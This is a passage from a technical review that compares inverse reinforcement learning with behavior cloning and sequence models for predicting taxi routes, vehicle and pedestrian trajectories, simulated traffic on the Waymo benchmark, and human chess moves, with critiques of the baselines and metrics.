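| Bayesian IRL | current | 5.84 | – | 6.67 | – |
| Plain recurrent network | all so far | 3.74 | 5.63 | 5.27 | 5.67 |
| Best road-constrained network | all so far | 3.12 | 3.96 | 4.21 | 3.96 |

On small Porto, the likelihood gap between the best network and Bayesian IRL is 2.72, so the network gives a typical trip about 15 times the probability that Bayesian IRL does. The gap between the best network and maximum-entropy IRL ranges from 2.6 to 4.9 across the four maps. Chance can't explain differences this large, because even small Porto has over 48,000 test trips, and two reported scores for the same network on that map differ by only 0.04.

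The road-constrained networks assign zero probability to segments that don't connect to the current one. A planner already has this information from the map it works on. Without the constraint, the network's NLL is 0.62 higher on the small Porto map and 1.71 higher on the large Shanghai map, where it has far more impossible segments to rule out. The unconstrained network still predicts better than either reward model on every map.

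The absence of a reward does not explain the whole gap, because reward models usually do about as well as a direct behavior model, or better, when neither uses the trip's history. The turn table that uses only the current segment is a direct model with the same information as the reward models: where the car is and where it is going. Bayesian IRL beats it on both small maps, by 0.36 and 0.73. Maximum-entropy IRL beats it on three of four maps, two of them by small margins, and loses badly on small Porto.

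But a turn table is a poor direct model. The four datasets have 21 to 94 trips per road segment, so a separate table for each destination has few trips to learn from. The recurrent networks instead learn a vector of several hundred numbers for each destination. Nearby destinations get similar vectors, so trips to one inform predictions for another. The comparisons leave out a network that receives the destination vector but not the history. Testing one would show how much of the gap comes from history and how much from sharing information between destinations.

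Without destinations, the best network's NLL is 1.3 to 1.6 per trip lower than the single-segment turn table's, and most of that improvement is presumably due to history. If history helped as much when the destination is known, it would explain roughly half to two thirds of the gap to Bayesian IRL. Knowing the destination lowers the best network's NLL by 3.7 to 4.2 per trip, which is more than either the gain from history or the gap to Bayesian IRL.

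The maximum-entropy model was also a weak example of a reward-based model, with a linear reward and only 20 parameters. Reward-based models may also score low because they were poorly fitted. Koch and Dugundji (2021), in *Limitations of Recursive Logit for Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Bicycle Route Choice*, describe the difficulty of fitting a recursive logit to about 30,000 bicycle trips in and around Amsterdam. The log-likelihood is undefined if the current weights leave the model's equations without a valid solution for even one observed trip. The usual remedy is to start with large penalties and take small first steps. A baseline fitted in a hurry could easily stop short of its best weights.

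### Why the route so far helps

A driver's earlier choices can improve predictions in two ways. They can reveal something the analyst doesn't know, such as the destination, or they can affect what the driver does next, as when a taxi driver has already searched one area for passengers and found none.

Zhang, Li and colleagues, in *TrajGAIL*, studied taxi drivers looking for passengers and people using public transit in Shenzhen. For one taxi driver, they collected all the searches that passed through the same grid cell at 10 a.m. and looked at which of the eight neighboring cells came next. The probabilities varied considerably depending on where the driver had come from, whereas a memoryless model has to give the same probabilities regardless of the earlier route.

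Zhang and colleagues then compared predictors with and without history, all trained by generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). In GAIL, a discriminator network learns to distinguish generated trajectories from real ones, while a policy network learns to generate trajectories that are harder to distinguish. On transit trips, the average log-likelihood on test data was −1.05 without history, −0.23 when the state included the last nine steps, and −0.22 for a transformer that used the whole history. For 50 randomly chosen taxi drivers, the transformer averaged about −1.21, which Zhang and colleagues report as an improvement of up to 73% on the other methods. The method without history was the worst of these, so its score was probably near −4.5.

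Every version used the same kind of training, so this is good evidence that history helps, but we can learn little from it about rewards. Zhang and colleagues treat the discriminator's output as a reward and give the discriminator the history too, so a reward model can also use history. But if the state has to contain the whole trip so far, there are too many states for planning to be computationally practical.

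The size of the benefit probably doesn't carry over to ordinary route choice. Taxis looking for passengers have no known destination, so a model has to infer the driver's intentions from past movement. A grid cell also lacks the car's direction of travel, which a directed road segment includes. The Porto results are consistent with this. Adding two earlier segments to the turn table lowers its NLL from 8.32 to 7.75 without the destination, but brings no improvement when the destination is included. Sparse data could produce the same pattern, though, because there are fewer examples of each longer history.

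### Adversarial IRL in Shanghai

In 2022, Zhao and Liang found what looks like the opposite ranking. They used 24,470 taxi trips from six days in April 2015, in a part of Shanghai with 712 road links and 664 destination links. They rotated through five random test sets, trained on up to 10,000 of the other trips, and repeated every experiment three times. Their adversarial IRL model beat behavior cloning on every score, including log-probability. Cloning beat the recursive logit. All three of their neural link-by-link models (adversarial IRL, cloning and a version of GAIL) beat the traditional models with p-values below 0.001.

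Adversarial IRL, like GAIL, trains a policy network π against a discriminator D, but the discriminator has a particular form:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a | s))

f(s, a) = g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here g is the estimated reward and h is a learned potential, so f is a shaped reward. All of these functions also take the destination and other context as inputs. If the policy network comes to match the drivers exactly, the discriminator can do no better than guess, so D = 1/2 everywhere and the first equation gives f = ln π. This is the log-policy reward that can reproduce any policy. h is meant to absorb the shaping, so that g is closer to what drivers care about.

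Zhao and Liang computed the log-probabilities from the policy network, without using a planner to turn the learned reward into a prediction. They therefore scored a direct policy that a reward helped to train, and its network has the same structure as the cloned one. The comparison is between two ways of training a network, so it doesn't show whether a reward and a planner predict people better than a network does.

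Cloning's lower log-probability is still surprising, because cloning maximizes exactly this score on the training trips. The cloned network could have represented any policy that adversarial training found, so if it did worse on new trips, it must have overfitted the training data or stopped at a poor solution. Zhao and Liang instead point out that cloning treats the steps of a trip as independent examples and ignores long-term reward. That may explain worse generated routes, but not the lower log-probability, since the log-probability of a trip is the sum of the log-probabilities of its steps.

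Overfitting seems more likely to be the cause. Cloning gave unstable results with small training sets and became more stable with larger ones. Zhao and Liang chose the number of training rounds for their own model through experiments, but they don't mention using a validation set to decide when to stop training the cloned network. Adversarial training may also act as regularization, because the policy trains on thousands of generated steps between random origins and destinations. If so, the benefit is real, but better regularization might give a cloned network some of it too.

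Unlike the rewards in the Pittsburgh model and the recursive logit, this model's reward depends on the destination, through inputs such as the remaining shortest-path distance. Removing these inputs raised the model's edit distance from 0.228 to 0.829, and generated trips often looped without arriving. Remaining distance also had by far the largest influence on the estimated reward.

A reward for getting closer to the destination helps the planner find a route, much as a potential would. Presumably it doesn't reflect a preference in the way that a penalty for left turns does. It makes the model easier to train, but the learned reward values then mix preferences with progress toward one particular place. Zhao and Liang see an advantage here, because a driver's preferences may really change with the distance left to go. It is hard to tell from the same trips whether the reward captures such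 a change or only helps with planning.

The recursive logit had neither these inputs nor a nonlinear reward. Its generated routes matched the recorded routes slightly less well than those of a path-based logit with five candidate routes, especially with little training data, even though its log-probability was reasonably good. Its loss to cloning is therefore evidence only against a linear reward that is the same for every destination. The comparison did not include a neural reward with a full planner.

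Drivers also differ from one another. Zhao and Liang observed 59 trips between one origin and destination, over 12 different routes. For the 50 drivers with the most trips, adding a learned vector for each driver to the adversarial model raised the log-probability per trip from −4.206 to −3.869. Most route models, with or without a reward, don't use information about who is driving.

The differences between the neural models may not matter much to a transport planner. When Zhao and Liang predicted total traffic on each link with the models, adversarial IRL was the most accurate and cloning was close behind. Training on 10,000 trips took about five hours for adversarial IRL, three hours for cloning and four minutes for the recursive logit. Computing the neural models' inputs took another hour.

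### Flexible rewards at the scale of Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* combines a flexible reward with a planner that searches the whole map, which the Shanghai experiment did not do, but it has no behavior cloning baseline. Its road network has 200 million states. The researchers used 110 million training routes and 10 million validation routes from a two-week period, and separated training from evaluation by date. They compared most of the models in nine metropolitan areas, including Cairo, Manila and Syracuse, and trained only the best configuration on the worldwide network.

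The researchers tried a linear reward, a neural network, and a separate adjustable reward for every road segment, which adds up to 360 million parameters worldwide. The table shows results for car trips in the nine areas. All the learned rewards in the table use the planner that randomizes only at the moment of choice, which the paper calls Bayesian IRL. Exact match is the share of trips for which the highest-reward route is identical to the real one. Overlap is the number of segments the two routes share, divided by the number that appear in either.

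| Reward | NLL | Exact match | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time plus hand-set penalties | none | 0.427 | 0.682 |
| Linear | 3.93 | 0.452 | 0.695 |
| Neural network | 3.62 | 0.462 | 0.696 |
| Separate reward per segment | 26.84 | 0.490 | 0.708 |
| Neural network plus reward per segment | 2.97 | 0.499 | 0.706 |

Most of the gain in exact matches comes from the per-segment reward. The neural network adds only 1 percentage point to the linear reward, while the per-segment reward adds almost 4.

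The planners that allow for randomness differed by less than half a percentage point in exact matches for car trips, with either the linear or the most flexible reward. Maximum margin planning, which doesn't allow for randomness, did about 3 points worse with both rewards. The researchers' own planner, receding horizon inverse planning, allows for randomness over a set number of steps and then assumes that the driver follows the best route. A horizon of 10 steps worked best and trained 70% faster than maximum-entropy IRL. The researchers suggest that people may weigh many options nearby and simplify what comes later. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. With the most flexible reward, the new planner matched 50.3% of car trips exactly, against 50.1% for maximum-entropy IRL (p = 0.051). For two-wheelers, its lead over the next-best planner had a p-value of 0.122.

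The improvement over the hand-set penalties is much clearer. Worldwide, the learned reward raised exact matches for car trips from 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative gain of 15.9%. For two-wheelers in the regions with data, the relative gain was 24.1%. Google applied the method in Maps, so an inferred reward can be useful in practice even if a direct model would predict the same trips better.

The accuracy figures are harder to interpret because the trips come from people who were using turn-by-turn navigation. Some of them presumably took a route because Google Maps suggested it, so the reward may partly fit the earlier routing system. The relative gains suggest that the new reward also captures where drivers departed from those suggestions, but the study doesn't separate the two effects.

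### When likelihood and accuracy disagree

Replacing the linear reward with a separate reward per segment raised exact matches from 0.452 to 0.490 but made the NLL almost seven times as large. The other planners show the same pattern. The reward with the best overlap score for car trips, 0.7095, had an NLL of 26.7. The choice of score therefore determines which reward looks better.

The scores can diverge because exact match depends only on which route has the highest total reward, while NLL depends on the probabilities the planner gives to the routes drivers took. Multiplying every reward by 20 leaves the highest-reward route unchanged but makes the probabilities far more extreme. Suppose half the drivers take each of two routes, and the model puts the routes' rewards 1 apart. The average NLL is 0.81. After multiplying by 20, it is 10.0, because the model now gives almost no probability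 to the lower-reward route, which half the drivers take. The exact-match score is 50% both times.

Something like this may have happened with the per-segment rewards. The researchers started all their models from the hand-set penalties. During training, the linear and neural rewards could rescale those penalties as a whole, while the per-segment model could only correct them one road at a time. Adding the neural network to the per-segment rewards lowered the NLL to 2.97 and slightly increased exact matches, so a model with per-segment rewards can still give good probabilities. But the Google Maps paper doesn't identify the cause, and a few trips with extremely low probabilities could also produce an average NLL of 26.8.

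The taxi data from 2017 show a similar reversal between two direct models. On the large Shanghai dataset without destinations, the plain recurrent network predicted 87.0% of next segments correctly, compared with 85.6% for the single-segment turn table. But the network's NLL was worse, at 11.52 compared with 9.22, because it gave some probability to segments that the car couldn't reach. This doesn't reduce accuracy as long as the top choice is right, but it raises the NLL at every step.

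The better score depends on the use. A navigation app has to show one good route, so Google's researchers reasonably cared most about the highest-reward path. A planner who wants to know how traffic divides among several routes needs the probabilities. Likelihood is more informative about whether people behave as a reward model assumes, because it tests the model's predictions of how often people deviate from the best route as well as which route is best.

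### What the per-segment rewards represent

Some of the largest per-segment rewards correct errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, so the hand-set penalties sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. The model learned a large positive correction for the gated segment. In Spokane, the map showed a road as drivable although posts blocked it, and the model learned a large negative correction there.

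These corrections improve predictions, and they would stay useful for trips to other destinations through the same streets, but they aren't drivers' preferences. If Nottingham actually locked the gate, a model that treated the correction as a preference would keep sending drivers toward it unless someone also removed the road from the map. The researchers acknowledge that their model will learn some rewards that don't reflect what users want.

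### The missing cloning baseline

Google's researchers chose rewards over policies mainly because sharing rewards among destinations has practical advantages, and they also cite the compounding errors of behavior cloning. These are good reasons for a company that answers routing requests around the world, but they don't show that a cloned policy would predict held-out trips less well. The recurrent networks in the 2017 study handled many destinations without a separate table for each, although their maps were thousands of times smaller.

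They also rejected a simpler design that would rank about five candidate routes from the existing Maps service. The route the driver took is often not among the candidates, so even a perfect ranking would miss it. This objection applies to any such ranking model, whether or not it uses a reward.

Tran and colleagues, whose literature search ran to August 2026, note that a neural policy can predict individual turns accurately and still fail to reach the destination, or shift drivers to the wrong alternatives after a road closure. They therefore recommend testing route models on the likelihood of complete paths, on whether generated trips reach their destinations, and on responses to tolls and closures. In their view, results on held-out trips support claims about the population and network that the data come from. They rate the transport evidence as strongest for planning on large networks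 and for rewards that depend on context, and as limited for transfer between networks.

The researchers in the Google Maps study divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward for each. When they applied a region's reward elsewhere, it performed worse, which they attribute to local preferences, so they decided against training in one small area and using the result worldwide. The per-segment rewards can't transfer, since each belongs to a particular road. But performance also dropped for the rewards that use general features such as road type and travel time, which one might have hoped would describe drivers everywhere.

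## Driving and walking: comparisons on recorded motion

A driver at a junction chooses among a few road links, but a car within its lane or a person crossing a square can move in any direction at any speed. A reward model of such motion has no short list of actions to sum over, so researchers lay a grid over the scene or score a limited set of sampled trajectories. Two experiments of this kind compare IRL and behavior cloning with almost everything else held fixed. IRL performs clearly better in one and slightly better in the other. But sequence models lead the main public benchmark of simulated traffic, where rewards appear mostly as training signals that engineers design.

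### How discretization changes the likelihood

A model that predicts where a car will be in one second gives a probability density, because any exact point has probability zero. The probability of a small square cell is roughly the density times the cell's area. Halving the side of the cells divides this probability by four and raises the NLL by ln 4 = 1.39, although the prediction hasn't changed. An NLL computed from the density itself depends on the units instead, and switching from meters to centimeters adds 9.2 for each position.

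When a model predicts a path one cell at a time, the NLL per move depends on the size of the cells. For example, suppose a vehicle drives 30 meters north along a trail with one fork, and the model gives each branch a probability of 0.5 and all the other moves on the path a probability of 1. The total NLL is 0.69. With 1-meter cells the path has 30 moves, so the NLL is 0.023 per move. With half-meter cells it has 60 moves, and the NLL per move is half as large.

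The grid's orientation also affects the NLL. If vehicles can only move north, south, east or west, a trail running northeast becomes a staircase of about 42 moves. A model that predicts the overall direction but not the order of the north and east moves gives each move a probability of 0.5, which adds about 29 to the total NLL. Turning the grid by 45 degrees would remove nearly all of this increase.

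Sampled trajectories have a similar problem, because the NLL depends on the number of candidates. A model that has learned nothing gives each of M candidates a probability of 1/M, so its NLL is ln M. Adding a near-copy of every candidate raises the NLL of any model by about ln 2.

Likelihoods can be compared between models scored on the same cells or candidates, because that choice affects both models in much the same way, but they usually can't be compared across papers. This is one reason researchers often report displacement errors, which are in meters or pixels regardless of the model's internal grid.

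### The same network with and without a reward

The cleanest likelihood comparison on continuous motion comes from off-road driving. In *Integrating kinematics and environment context into deep inverse reinforcement learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) recorded more than 1,000 trajectories of an all-terrain vehicle with more than five drivers. Each trajectory was about 20 to 40 meters long. They used 90% for training and 10% for testing. The task is to predict the path ahead from the terrain and the vehicle's recent motion, without knowing the driver's destination.

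Zhang and colleagues use a map of 80 by 80 meters, divided into 1-meter cells. For each cell, a convolutional network receives the maximum height, variance in height, average color and position. It also receives the vehicle's speed, heading and path curvature over the past five seconds. The network outputs a reward for each cell, and a planner turns the rewards into probabilities for four moves. For behavior cloning, they keep the same network and inputs, but the network outputs four action probabilities per cell instead of a reward.

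| Model | NLL per move | Typical probability of the recorded move | Hausdorff distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRL | 0.69 | 0.50 | 6.71 |
| Behavior cloning | 0.87 | 0.42 | 10.54 |
| IRL without speed, heading and curvature | 1.33 | 0.26 | 25.46 |
| Random moves | 1.35 | 0.26 | 25.62 |
| Kalman filter | none | none | 9.12 |

The Hausdorff distance is the largest distance from a point on one path to the nearest point on the other. Here it is averaged over 1,000 paths sampled from the model. The Kalman filter extrapolates the vehicle's current speed and steering and ignores the terrain.

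The likelihood gap is −0.18 per move, in favor of IRL. Over 30 moves this adds up to −5.4, so IRL gives a typical recorded path of that length more than 200 times the probability that cloning does. The size of the gap is uncertain because there are only about 100 test paths and no standard errors.

Removing the recent motion worsens IRL's score by 0.64 per move, over three times the gap between IRL and cloning. A comparison with this weaker version of IRL would have made cloning look much better. Zhang and colleagues explain that earlier reward models could do without the vehicle's motion because they were given the destination. A model given neither can predict that the vehicle will stay on the trail, but not which way it will go.

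It is less clear why IRL beats cloning when both have the same inputs. The reward depends only on the cell, which restricts the policies it can produce, but this restriction may have helped with around 900 training paths. Overfitting is a less likely explanation than it was in the Shanghai route study, because Zhang and colleagues stopped training each model when its results on a validation set showed that it had begun to overfit. But they trained the cloning model with the settings they used for their own model, which may not suit cloning.

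The planner may also have given IRL access to more of the map. For each cell, the part of the network that processes terrain uses an area of about 20 by 20 cells, so the cloned policy there depends only on terrain within roughly 10 meters. The planner combines rewards from the entire map, so a blocked trail 25 meters ahead can lower the probability of turning onto it now. A cloned network with a wider field of view would have the same information. Until someone tests one on this data, the result supports planning as a way to use distant terrain but doesn't show that drivers maximize a reward.

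### Grid plans for pedestrians and cars

*Trajectory Forecasts in Unknown Environments Conditioned on Grid-Based Plans* (Deo and Trivedi, 2020) uses a reward model for only one part of a larger predictor. The scene is divided into a grid of 25 by 25 cells, and a network assigns each cell one reward for passing through and another for stopping there, so the model can infer likely destinations as well as routes. A maximum-entropy planner turns these rewards into a policy with five actions (four moves and "end"). The predictor then samples many paths, called "plans" in the paper, from this policy.

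A plan does not specify timing, so a slow cyclist and a fast one can cross the same cells. A recurrent network therefore uses each plan and the agent's recent motion to generate positions over time. Clustering then reduces the sampled trajectories to a small set of K predictions.

To test whether IRL helped, Deo and Trivedi replaced the reward and planner with a cloned policy on the same grid and kept the trajectory generator. They also tested a version without plans, which used random noise to produce varied predictions. They used two datasets: the Stanford drone dataset, which contains pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles filmed from above on a university campus, with separate scenes for training and testing, and nuScenes, which contains urban driving in Boston and Singapore.

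| Measure | No plans | Cloned plans | IRL plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford: average error, best of 5 (pixels) | 18.28 | 15.93 | 15.90 |
| Stanford: average error, best of 20 (pixels) | 12.17 | 11.56 | 10.97 |
| Stanford: final error, best of 5 (pixels) | 36.71 | 30.29 | 30.48 |
| Stanford: final error, best of 20 (pixels) | 20.98 | 19.51 | 18.40 |
| nuScenes: average error, best of 5 (meters) | 1.77 | 1.47 | 1.45 |
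| nuScenes: average error, best of 10 (meters) | 1.27 | 1.15 | 1.16 |
| nuScenes: miss rate, best of 10 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| nuScenes: share of predicted points off the road | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

On the Stanford data, IRL lowers the best-of-20 average error by about 5% relative to cloning, but the best-of-5 errors are nearly equal. On nuScenes, the two methods have nearly the same average error, and IRL has slightly fewer misses and off-road points. Cloning does slightly better on two of the eight measures. Without standard errors or repeated training runs, differences of 0.01 or 0.02 meters are very weak evidence that either method is better.

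In most rows, adding plans reduces error more than changing the source of the plans. On nuScenes, adding cloned plans lowers the best-of-5 error by 0.30 meters, and replacing them with IRL plans lowers it by another 0.02 meters. The exception is the best-of-20 error on the Stanford data, which the two changes reduce by about the same amount.

These numbers don't measure the difference in likelihood between the models, because a best-of-20 error uses only the prediction closest to the recorded trajectory and ignores the probability the model assigned to that prediction. A model can lower this error by spreading its predictions more widely. IRL's advantage on the Stanford data grows with the number of predictions. This would fit with IRL producing more varied plans, but the experiment doesn't test this directly.

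A year later, Deo switched to cloning in *Multimodal Trajectory Prediction Conditioned on Lane-Graph Traversals* (Deo, Wolff and Beijbom, 2021), which replaces the grid with a graph whose nodes are stretches of lane up to 20 meters long. Edges connect each stretch to the next one or to a neighboring lane, and a cloned policy gives the probability of each edge. On nuScenes, the best-of-5 error fell from the earlier model's 1.45 meters to 1.30, the best-of-10 error from 1.16 to 1.00, and the best-of-10 miss rate from 0.46 to 0.37.

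Deo and colleagues don't test an IRL policy on the lane graph, so their results don't show that cloning caused this improvement. They also give no reason for dropping IRL. Their criticisms of the earlier model are that its image-based map loses information about how lanes connect and that it can't generate different speeds along the same path. The new model fixes both problems. The second fix matters, since removing the random input that varies the speed raises the best-of-10 error from 1.01 to 1.10 meters in their tests.

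Cloning was probably attractive because the map encoder, the policy and the trajectory generator could be trained together, without running a planner inside the training loop. A lane graph also leaves less for a planner to do, since every path through it is a legal route. Because each node has only a few edges to choose from, adding a reward helps less.

### Candidate trajectories on a highway

A grid works poorly on a highway, where the main decisions are about speed and lane. In *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Wu and Lv (2020) instead generate about 30 smooth candidate trajectories for the next five seconds. Each candidate has a target speed within 5 m/s of the current speed and either stays in the lane or moves to a neighboring one. The reward is a weighted sum of features such as speed, acceleration, closeness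 to other cars, and how hard the maneuver would force them to brake. The maximum-entropy formula turns the candidates' rewards into probabilities.

Huang and colleagues used data from a 640-meter stretch of US Highway 101. They fitted separate weights for each of 100 drivers. They also fitted one set of weights for all drivers, using 150 trajectories from 20 vehicles. The average log-likelihood per trajectory was −2.06 with individual weights and −2.41 with shared weights. Choosing uniformly at random among 30 candidates would score −3.40.

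Both values are for training data, and neither is strictly a probability. The paper's formula divides the exponentiated reward of the recorded trajectory by a sum over the generated candidates, which need not include the recorded trajectory. The result would exceed 1 if that trajectory's reward were high enough.

On test data, Huang and colleagues measured the distance between the predicted and real final positions, using the closest of the three most probable candidates. The average error was 2.07 meters with individual weights and 2.68 with shared weights. Standard hand-built rules for following cars and changing lanes had an error of 4.50 meters, and assuming constant velocity gave 4.99. These two baselines made only one prediction each, while the reward models had three. The experiment didn't include a cloned policy or a neural network trained to predict trajectories, so we can't tell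 whether the reward helps or whether any model fitted to this data would do as well.

The training and test segments aren't fully separate. Each vehicle's recording lasts 50 to 70 seconds and yields 50 five-second segments, so neighboring segments must overlap by several seconds. Huang and colleagues randomly assigned 35 segments to training and 15 to testing, so most test segments share some driving with the training data. This overlap helps the individual weights more than the shared ones, though seven adjustable weights leave little room for overfitting. The test also replays the recorded movements of surrounding cars, which wouldn't be available in a real prediction. When a forecast replaced them, the error with individual weights rose to 2.32 meters.

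The most useful result here for interpreting likelihoods is that a change to how the candidates are simulated improved the training likelihood but made predictions worse. In the main model, surrounding cars brake if the driver cuts in front of them. When Huang and colleagues removed these reactions, the training log-likelihood improved from −2.06 to −2.02, but the test error increased from 2.07 to 2.15 meters. With shared weights, the likelihood improved by a similar amount, and the test error increased from 2.68 to 3.17 meters.

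If the simulation assumes that other cars never brake, more candidate trajectories end in a crash. A large fixed penalty then reduces the probability of those trajectories to almost zero and raises the probability of the rest. The recorded trajectory becomes more probable even if the model has learned nothing new about the driver, much as a shorter list of routes improves a path model's score.

### The Waymo benchmark and its realism score

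Comparing many kinds of model requires a score that doesn't depend on each model's own grid or candidates. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes such a benchmark for simulated traffic, introduced by the self-driving car company Waymo. A model receives a map and 1.1 seconds of recorded motion for up to 128 agents, which include a self-driving car and the cars, cyclists and pedestrians around it. The model then simulates the agents' next eight seconds 32 times, in steps of a tenth of a second.

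In principle the score would be the log-likelihood of what really happened. But the joint motion of dozens of agents has far too many dimensions to estimate this from 32 samples, and many models can generate samples without being able to compute their probabilities. The benchmark therefore reduces each simulation to nine measurements:

- speed, acceleration, turning speed and turning acceleration
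- distance to the nearest object, time to collision, and whether a collision occurs
- distance to the edge of the road, and whether the agent leaves the road

For each agent and measurement, the evaluation builds a histogram from the 32 simulations and looks up the probability of the recorded values. It takes the geometric mean of these probabilities over time and then a weighted average over the nine measurements. In the 2023 version, collisions and road departures counted twice as much as the others.

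The histogram for a measurement like speed combines all time steps, so that a simulated car isn't penalized for braking a second earlier than the real one. As a result, even a perfect copy of the recording doesn't score 1. For example, if a car stands still for four seconds and drives at 10 m/s for the other four, and all 32 simulations copy it exactly, half the values in the histogram are at each speed. Every recorded speed then has a probability of 0.5, and the geometric mean of these probabilities is also 0.5. In 2023, a copy of the recorded trajectories scored 0.722 overall.

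This score is based on likelihoods but differs from the held-out log-likelihood of a trajectory. It treats the nine measurements separately, so a model could match the distributions of speeds and distances without matching how drivers slow down when the distance shrinks. It also averages the measurements' probabilities rather than the logarithms of those probabilities, so one very improbable measurement can't ruin the total. A model therefore scores higher for getting typical behavior right than for covering rare behavior.

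The score rewards a realistic spread of outcomes. Montali and colleagues found that a motion predictor scored 11% higher when its 32 simulations varied than when they were identical. The 2023 winner scored 0.645 with an average displacement error of 3.86 meters. A model that repeated its single most likely prediction had a smaller error, 2.50 meters, but scored 0.575.

Errors can compound quickly. When the same predictor updated its prediction ten times per second instead of twice, it relied on its own output more often, and its score fell from 0.575 to 0.338. The winning entry was the only one trained on its own simulated motion.

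### Sequence models in the lead

Most of the leading models are now sequence models that treat traffic as a language. They divide motion into half-second pieces, replace each piece with the closest entry in a fixed vocabulary, and use a transformer trained to predict every agent's next piece from the map and all agents' motion so far. SMART, an influential model of this kind, was trained on more than a billion pieces.

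Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026), in *RLFTSim*, compare 13 other entries with their own model on the benchmark's private test data, using the 2025 weights. Some of the results are:

| Model | Kind of model | Realism score |
|---|---|---|
| RLFTSim | SMART, fine-tuned by reinforcement learning | 0.7867 |
| TrajTok | next-piece prediction | 0.7861 |
| SMART with CAT-K | SMART, fine-tuned on its own simulations | 0.7856 |
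| UniMM | mixture model | 0.7839 |
| SMART, retrained | next-piece prediction | 0.7824 |
| VBD | diffusion model | 0.7375 |

The order of the top three is uncertain. Their scores are within 0.0011 of each other, and the standard error of a score on the validation data is about 0.0003. The scores can't be compared with the 0.722 for copied recordings in 2023, because the weights have changed and the benchmark now includes traffic-light violations.

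CAT-K deals with compounding errors without using a reward. During training, the model simulates traffic, and at each step it picks whichever of its most probable next pieces of motion stays closest to the recorded trajectory. This teaches it what to do when it is slightly off the recorded path. The method raised SMART's score from 0.7824 to 0.7856, which is most of the improvement that reinforcement learning achieved.

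None of the leading models infers drivers' rewards, according to Ahmadi and colleagues' descriptions. This is good evidence that a model can simulate traffic realistically without inferring rewards, but weaker evidence that reward models would do worse, because the comparison doesn't include one. The benchmark also suits direct models because it provides nearly 487,000 training scenes and tests models on scenes of the same kind. A reward model would have to plan for dozens of agents who respond to one another, which is presumably a large part of why researchers haven't entered one.

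### Collision penalties as fine-tuning signals

Reinforcement learning is another way to reduce compounding errors. The model simulates whole scenes, and training makes those with higher rewards more probable. The obvious reward is a penalty for collisions and for leaving the road. Ahmadi and colleagues cite earlier work on planning for a single car in which safety rewards reduced collisions in rare scenarios by over 38%.

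Such penalties can backfire when the goal is to simulate human traffic. Ahmadi and colleagues fine-tuned the same SMART model with several rewards and tested each version on the validation data.

| Reward used for fine-tuning | Realism score | Map-based part of the score | Best-of-32 average error (meters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7804 | 0.9167 | 1.302 |
| Collisions and road departures | 0.7786 | 0.9117 | 1.346 |
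| The same, plus distance from the recording | 0.7803 | 0.9162 | 1.331 |
| The realism score itself | 0.7830 | 0.9182 | 1.315 |

Penalizing collisions and road departures made the traffic less realistic, even on road-related measurements. Montali and colleagues had warned in 2023 that minimizing collisions can remove rare behavior that belongs in the data, because real drivers are sometimes distracted and do collide. A simulator where nobody makes mistakes would also be a poor test for a self-driving car.

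The benchmark's own score worked best as a reward. Because this score describes a whole set of simulations, Ahmadi and colleagues reward each simulation by how much the score would drop without it. The improvement is real but somewhat circular, because the model trains on the measure later used to rank it. All the rewards, including this one, increased the average displacement error. Ahmadi and colleagues acknowledge that the score is only a proxy for realism.

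A learned reward also need not describe anyone's preferences. Choi, Min and Choi (2019), in *Regularizing Neural Networks for Future Trajectory Prediction via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, train a reward function to score recorded positions higher than those a recurrent network predicts, while the network learns to close the gap. This lowered the average error from 27.96 to 23.13 pixels on the Stanford drone data, but only from 0.58 to 0.56 meters on videos of pedestrian crowds. The reward is used only during training, to make the network give more weight to the surroundings.

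Fine-tuning has a closer mathematical connection to maximum-entropy IRL than this suggests. The training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, as it does in RLFTSim. If π₀ is the original model, R the reward and β the strength of that penalty, the best possible fine-tuned model satisfies

P(trajectory) ∝ π₀(trajectory) · exp(R(trajectory) / β)

This is the maximum-entropy formula with a total reward of ln π₀ + R/β. The first term is the log-policy reward, which contains everything the direct model has learned from people. The second term is the engineers' reward, scaled by 1/β, which corrects the first.

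Suppose the original model collides in 3% of simulations and real cars collide in 1% of recordings. Adjusting the collision penalty until the two rates match would be IRL with a single feature, and the fitted penalty R/β would be −1.12. If the original model already collided in 1% of simulations, the fitted penalty would be zero, and if it collided less often than real cars, the fit would produce a positive reward for collisions. The fitted value would differ across these three cases even though drivers would dislike crashing equally in all of them.

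## Games: predicting human moves with and without planning

In most games the rules define the objective, so researchers don't have to infer a reward from behavior. They can give a planner the true goal, such as winning at chess, and compare its predictions with those of a model that copies human moves. This mainly tests the planner, because if a model with the right reward predicts people badly, its assumptions about how people plan are wrong. A chess player may also want to save time on the clock or try out an attack, but researchers still know the player's reward much better than they know a taxi driver's preferences.

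### Copying human moves in chess

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, trained a neural network called Maia by behavior cloning on games from Lichess, a chess site. They trained nine versions, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900, on 12 million games each. Lichess ratings average about 1500, and one player in ten is rated above 2000. The test set for each band has about 500,000 positions and leaves out the first five moves by each side, which many players know by heart, and all moves by players with less than 30 seconds left.

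The Maia paper compares Maia with two chess engines built to win. Stockfish searches through possible continuations and evaluates the resulting positions. Leela Chess Zero (Leela) uses a neural network that learned by playing against itself. The models are scored on match accuracy, the share of positions in which the model's top move is the one the person played.

| Model | Best match accuracy in any rating band |
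|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 35.4% |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 41.1% |
| Leela, strongest version tested | 46.0% |
| Maia 1100 | 50.8% |
| Maia 1900 | 52.9% |

Maia's lowest accuracy was 46%, when the 1900 version predicted the moves of 1100-rated players. This was as high as the best result of either engine. Maia also predicted large mistakes better than Leela did.

Shallow search is a poor model of amateurs' mistakes. Stockfish's depth is the number of half-moves it looks ahead, and people often limit it to make the engine beatable. But the stronger versions predicted the moves of players at almost every rating better than the weaker ones did, including players who look much less far ahead than the engine.

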